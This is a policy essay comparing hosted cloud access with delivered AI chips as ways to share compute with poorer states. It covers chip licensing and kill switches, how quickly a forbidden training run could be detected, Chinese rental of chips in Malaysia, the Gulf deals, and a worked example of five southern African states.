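In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could exploit such features. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Chip Security Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access. Only one commercial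 phone ever included it. The center also considers location checks unreliable and untested at scale.

The comparison fits licensing better than location checks. Licensing necessarily gives someone the power to stop a chip, even if everyone can read the design. In a location check, the chip signs a random number, which doesn't give the server access to the chip's data or a way to switch it off. Any added software can contain flaws, but publishing the code, as Nvidia has done with its monitoring program, helps outsiders find them.

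Sharing that power would help. Petrie suggests requiring each licence to be signed by several regulators, or by a fraction of them such as two thirds. Suppose the supplier, the recipient and an international body each hold a key. If all three have to sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. If any two signatures are enough, the supplier can't shut down a hospital on its own, and the recipient can't renew its own licences without another party's agreement. The international body would then have the deciding vote in most disputes.

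The regulator could also give clinics six months of licences in advance. A health ministry needs this protection against a sudden cut-off, but Petrie treats stockpiling as a weakness because owners could keep using their chips after a regulator had stopped approving new licences. The supplier's risk depends on the number of chips. In six months, 64 H100s at ordinary utilisation could perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the treaty draft's limit, while 1,000 could perform more than six times that limit.

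Suppliers worry about compliance costs and lost sales. Given a choice of similar chips, a ministry may prefer one without a foreign off switch, even if it is slower. Petrie points out that restrictions could also increase sales, since governments might allow exports of licensed chips to customers who can't buy ordinary ones. A law covering every American manufacturer would stop them from competing by leaving the controls out, but it would not bind foreign manufacturers.

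## Hosted access compared with delivered hardware

Policy papers on AI chips commonly treat hosted access as the safer way to share compute. Heim and Egan (2023) made this case to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They argue that an exporter has no oversight of a chip after the first sale, while a cloud company can keep checking its customer, meter the work and stop the service at any stage.

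A host can do all of these things, but for about four years many hosts in Southeast Asia had no clear duty to do them for their Chinese customers and had a commercial reason not to.

### Timely detection

The standard inspection agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from the early 1970s, sets the goal of "timely detection" when a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material. How quickly inspectors must detect the diversion depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into weapon components, which is about seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency therefore aims to detect a loss of unirradiated plutonium within a month and a loss of low-enriched uranium within a year.

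For shared compute, the equivalent period runs from the start of a forbidden job until it has produced a model that would concern the supplier. Suppose a recipient with 2,000 H100s secretly starts a 100-day training run, and someone notices it on day 10. At 40% utilisation, the full run would take about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train GPT-4.

| What the supplier can do | Run stops | FLOP completed |
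|---|---|---|
| Have the host close the account | Day 10 | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| Refuse to renew 30-day on-chip licences | Day 30 at the latest | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Persuade the recipient to stop after two months of pressure | Day 70 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Nothing that works | Day 100 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |

The run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty draft's limit, on day 15, and only the host stops it before then. A supplier that could tolerate a somewhat larger model might find the licences good enough if the recipient hadn't broken them.

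Even for a host, detection on day 10 is not always early enough. If the recipient could keep the chips at their 8-bit peak, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. For delivered hardware, day 10 is also an optimistic assumption. A host meters use continuously, while a supplier that inspects every three months would wait an average of 45 days for the next visit if the run began at a random time.

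Closing the account doesn't recover copies of the half-trained model that the customer has already downloaded. At one gigabit a second, a 70-billion-parameter model would take nineteen minutes to download, and the customer could then continue training it elsewhere. A host that limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second would lengthen the download to 31 hours and have a reasonable chance of stopping it before the customer has the latest copy.

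### Chinese companies and rented chips

In neighbouring countries, Chinese companies could rent the advanced American chips that they could not lawfully buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) asks why anyone would smuggle chips when data centres could sell the same computing power into China in apparent compliance with the law.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. IFP added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented from foreign cloud companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the same research, puts the compute available to China at the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s,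 including about 1 million that it rents. The rented share is therefore about 22%, so the "quarter" is either rounded up or allows for growth later in the year.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that China rents about a fifth of all its AI compute and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The table lists these estimates alongside Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling.

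| Estimate | What it counts | Date | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Rented | 2026 | 1 million | 22% of China's AI compute |
| IFP | Rented | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% of China's AI compute |
| ChinaTalk | Rented, in large clusters | November 2026 | 1.2 million | A third of compute usable for frontier training |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled | End of 2025 | 660,000 | About a third of China's AI compute |

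Rental looks like the larger channel in 2026, but the comparison is loose because the dates differ by about a year and the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, 1.6 million, exceeds both estimates of current rentals. Hosting by itself did not keep advanced chips away from Chinese developers, who got perhaps a million H100s' worth of computing power from chips that stayed outside China.

A host in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, could know exactly who its customer was and still serve it, because that was its business. Most of this hosted access therefore wasn't a failure of monitoring in the usual sense. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites in ChinaTalk's count, would lose 69% of its revenue if it turned away a single technology company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

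Hosted access did not necessarily give anyone outside the host much information, either. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the arguments for leaving cloud access unregulated: it lets the American government observe Chinese technology companies, preserves the market share of American cloud services and keeps leverage for later. The leverage was real, but the government's view seems to have been limited. ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third in April 2026 and then, with a new model, at a fifth in November. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses compute without something like customer verification. The pool of rentable compute is also large enough to hide a great deal of use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022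 to 2025 were commercially available to rent.

Heim and Egan worried in 2023 that Chinese developers might rent compute for ordinary tasks and so free their own chips for training. A host can contribute to a frontier model this way even if it enforces every term of its contract. As an inexpensive remedy, Heim and Egan suggested that American cloud companies report every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region, even when no single customer was large enough to need closer checks.

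### How fast the rentals could stop

The same episode also gives some evidence in favour of hosting, because hosted access is easier to withdraw than smuggled chips are to recover. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026, after American officials expressed concern and before BIS issued its rule on remote access.

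Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites two reports published after the rule. Reuters reported that Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported surplus data centre capacity in Asia. Neither report proves that the rule will work, because existing hosts have until February 2027 to obtain licences and Chinese developers also face American efforts to make models harder to copy through distillation.

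Rented compute is also easier to find than smuggled chips. ChinaTalk examined Epoch AI's records of overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants and found that three sites in Johor, few enough for an official to visit in a week, held about 94% of the recorded computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that stopping each additional tenth of China's rented compute would delay its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The estimate does not cover the quality of Chinese models, and it depends heavily on how strictly the Commerce Department enforces the rule.

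Stopping rentals can also make delivered chips more tempting to steal. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia set its partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers, while the black-market price of a rack of newer B300 chips climbed to $2.8 million. A sharing programme that delivers hardware must account for those prices even if its recipients have no connection to China.

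A host also has to be independent of the user it is supposed to restrain. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk, but BIS returned the applications without action. If BIS had approved them, the chips would have been in professionally run data centres outside China, but they would still have been delivered hardware for safety purposes, because the operator and the restricted user would have been the same company.

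A host that the donor paid directly would have better incentives than a Johor landlord, but it would still need a contractual duty to check its users and a penalty for failing to.

### The two forms compared

With a competent and independent host, the comparison looks like this:

| | Hosted access | Delivered hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Host has usage, power and network records for every job | Supplier has reports, inspections and any readings built into the chips |
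| Speed of cut-off | Minutes, once the host decides | When a licence runs out, if the chips need one; otherwise months or never |
| Diversion | Users can lend out their accounts | Users can lend out accounts, and owners can move or sell chips |
| Secrecy of recipients' data | Host may be able to read it unless the chips encrypt it during use | Recipient keeps it, apart from what inspectors see |
| Dependence on others | Host, its government or a broken cable can stop all work | Chips keep running, but repairs and replacements come from abroad |
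| Cost | Rent, usually for the hours reserved | Chips, building, power and technicians, even when the chips are idle |
| Value to local industry | Skills in building and using models | The same, plus construction and data centre operation |

Hosting is clearly better on the first three rows, the ones that matter for preventing frontier training. Owning the chips would give the recipient more secrecy and independence.

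Either form could cost less. At $31,000 each, 2,000 H100s would cost about $62 million. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $2.3 million a year, excluding cooling. If a host charged an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, renting all 2,000 around the clock would cost $35 million a year, so 21 months of rent would equal the purchase price. A group of states that could keep the chips busy for four years would probably save money by owning them, even after paying for a building. A group that needed them for six months of the year, or had no reliable electricity, would do better to rent.

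### The recipients' objections

Hosted access is safe for a supplier because the host can stop a forbidden training run in minutes. This also makes it risky for the recipient, since the host can just as quickly cut off the computing that a tax office or hospital relies on, even for reasons unrelated to AI.

This has happened with ordinary cloud services. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. India had not. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A large company in a large country could get a hearing quickly, but a ministry in Malawi with an account in Norway might have to hire lawyers in Oslo.

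Wealthier states have similar worries. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) supports American leadership in AI but warns that even close allies are calling for compute from outside the United States. She thinks the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, showed other countries that the United States is willing and able to control their access. Because one administration announced quotas and the next abandoned them, governments have little reason to assume that their current allocations will last.

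Recipients could protect themselves by keeping an up-to-date copy of their models and data and arranging for a second host to take over. But the supplier wants to keep partly trained models on site. The two sides can meet both aims for approved services. A host could let the health ministry export its clinic assistant every night, since reviewers have already examined it, and hold back copies from research accounts until someone has checked them. The ministry would still need other chips to run the copy. A single eight-chip server would be enough to run a reduced service with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a programme could deliver one to each recipient as a reserve.

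Local machines also have an economic argument in their favour, which is that developing countries could use them to build their own technology. Some panellists argued this at a 2025 discussion on sharing compute, reported in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). OpenAI's Ivy Lau-Schindewolf argued that people could benefit from AI sooner through services such as WhatsApp, without waiting for new data centres. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells remote access, but she has a point about speed. The moderator, Fabro Steibel of Brazil's Institute for Technology and Society, said that Brazil has 0.2% of the world's computing power and needs access, but not necessarily its own capacity.

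Delivered hardware doesn't make a recipient fully independent either, since the chips will eventually need replacing. But it does give the recipient time to find an alternative, which Nayara didn't have.

### Foreign-run data centres in the Gulf

When a foreign operator runs a data centre on the recipient's territory, the recipient gets some of the local benefits while the operator keeps control of the accounts. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are the largest test of this arrangement, though both can pay for their own chips.

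Under an agreement announced in May 2025, the United States and the UAE planned a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the United States would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan. The Saudi agreement was looser, consisting of more than $80 billion in AI investments in both directions, spread across many agreements between companies. When Egan wrote in July 2025, the governments were still working out the details, including the security measures.

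Reuters reported in May 2025 that about a fifth of the Emirati chips would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In the terms used here, G42's share would be delivered hardware and the rest hosted access. G42 would receive 100,000 chips a year. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training in about five months. One year's share would also equal the highest total that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country outside the closest allies to accumulate.

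In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. The approvals are a slower start than half a million chips a year, and they resemble delivery in instalments.

Egan wants the United States to keep frontier training at home and in closely allied countries, and to give other partners compute below the frontier. She therefore calls for safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in AI compute. The Gulf agreements show that a supplier's commercial and diplomatic interests can lead it to offer very generous terms, but they are a poor guide to what a small state without oil money could negotiate.

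### 2,000 chips for five states

Suppose a donor offers 2,000 H100s to Malawi and four other southern African states, with 400 for each. Together the chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days. A single state's share would take 73 days.

If the chips are hosted abroad, a Norwegian company runs all 2,000, meters each state's use and caps the group's total. States can lend one another unused hours, so Malawi could use 1,000 chips for a month during an epidemic. If one state starts a forbidden run on its own share, the host has more than two months to notice before the run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP. All five states depend on the same company, on the Norwegian government and on whatever conditions the United States attached to the chips.

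If the hardware is delivered to each state, every government receives 50 servers containing 400 chips. A state that seizes its servers gets only those 400 chips, and no neighbour can switch them off. But the states can't easily train one large model together, because the links between their capitals are too slow. Inspection is also harder than at a single site. To have a 95% chance of discovering that a state has lost 5% of its chips, an inspector has to check about 55 of the 400. Inspecting all five sites this way means checking 275 chips, compared with 58 to detect the same percentage loss from 2,000 chips in one place.

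An American company could run the whole allocation in one of the five states, for example in Lusaka, Zambia. The donor could monitor use almost as closely and cut off access almost as quickly as with the Norwegian host, and Zambia would get the construction work and some technical jobs. The new danger is that the Zambian army could seize the building. The operator could close the accounts and erase the stored models in time, but the army would still have all 2,000 chips. On-chip licences would be most useful in this arrangement, as an emergency backup rather than a routine control. The other four states would have to worry about both the operator and the Zambian government.

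In this arrangement, the five states own a regional data centre together and appoint its staff. For the donor, this is delivered hardware, because the recipients choose the operator. The states have some reason to watch each other, since a secret military project by one would threaten its neighbours. Such a project would stay secret only if technicians from all five countries missed it or kept quiet. This protection disappears if the five governments agree to break the terms together. If suspending a member takes four votes out of five, the accused state and one friend can block it. Excluding the accused and requiring three of the other four votes would prevent that. The donor could also install its own sealed power meters and network monitors, so that it would at least learn of a violation without relying on the five states.

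A multilateral host is an international body that owns or rents the chips and lends them to the five states. Steibel's proposal for a "Gavi for AI", named after the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, is similar. Steibel described three working groups, one to raise and account for money, one to specify what to buy, and one to decide how to share it. Pooled buying would strengthen the members' bargaining position with chip suppliers. But a vaccine dose has only one use, so Gavi offers little guidance on stopping misuse. A compute alliance would need a fourth group with access to the meters and the power to suspend a user.

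A multilateral host would best protect recipients from a dispute with one donor, as long as no donor could order a suspension alone. It would have to be much larger than anything offered so far. At the same panel, Canada's representative described a $10 million commitment, made with Britain's development ministry, to an "equal compute network". That would pay for about 320 H100s, with nothing left for buildings or power. The host would also still need chips from American companies, so the United States could refuse it replacements even without a seat on its board.

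For this group, a foreign or multilateral host, with a small reserve of hardware delivered to each country, would suit a donor worried about frontier training. If the five states were more worried about being cut off, they would have good reason to insist on the regional centre, and the donor could respond by offering fewer chips.

### Penalties for a breach

A host can match the penalty to the offence. In the five-state programme, each state has about 3.5 million chip-hours a year. If a university ran an undeclared job of 50,000 chip-hours, the host could deduct twice that amount, or about 3% of the state's annual allocation. For an attempted run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the host could suspend all the state's research accounts for a year without affecting its clinics or the other four states.

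A supplier that delivers hardware has less precise ways to enforce the terms than one that hosts it. Heim and Egan note that it can still punish a violation after the fact, for example with sanctions. It can also withhold spare parts and future deliveries, but at a regional centre this would punish not only the offender but also four states that had kept to the terms.

Hosts need penalties too, because the other penalties don't work if the host ignores violations. American officials can threaten a commercial data centre with the loss of future chip supplies, as they do under the November 2026 rule, and few commercial data centres could survive for long without new chips. That threat is weaker against a multilateral host, because cutting off its supply would mainly hurt the recipients. A programme could instead let the donors move the allocation to another operator if an outside audit found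 that the host had failed to act.
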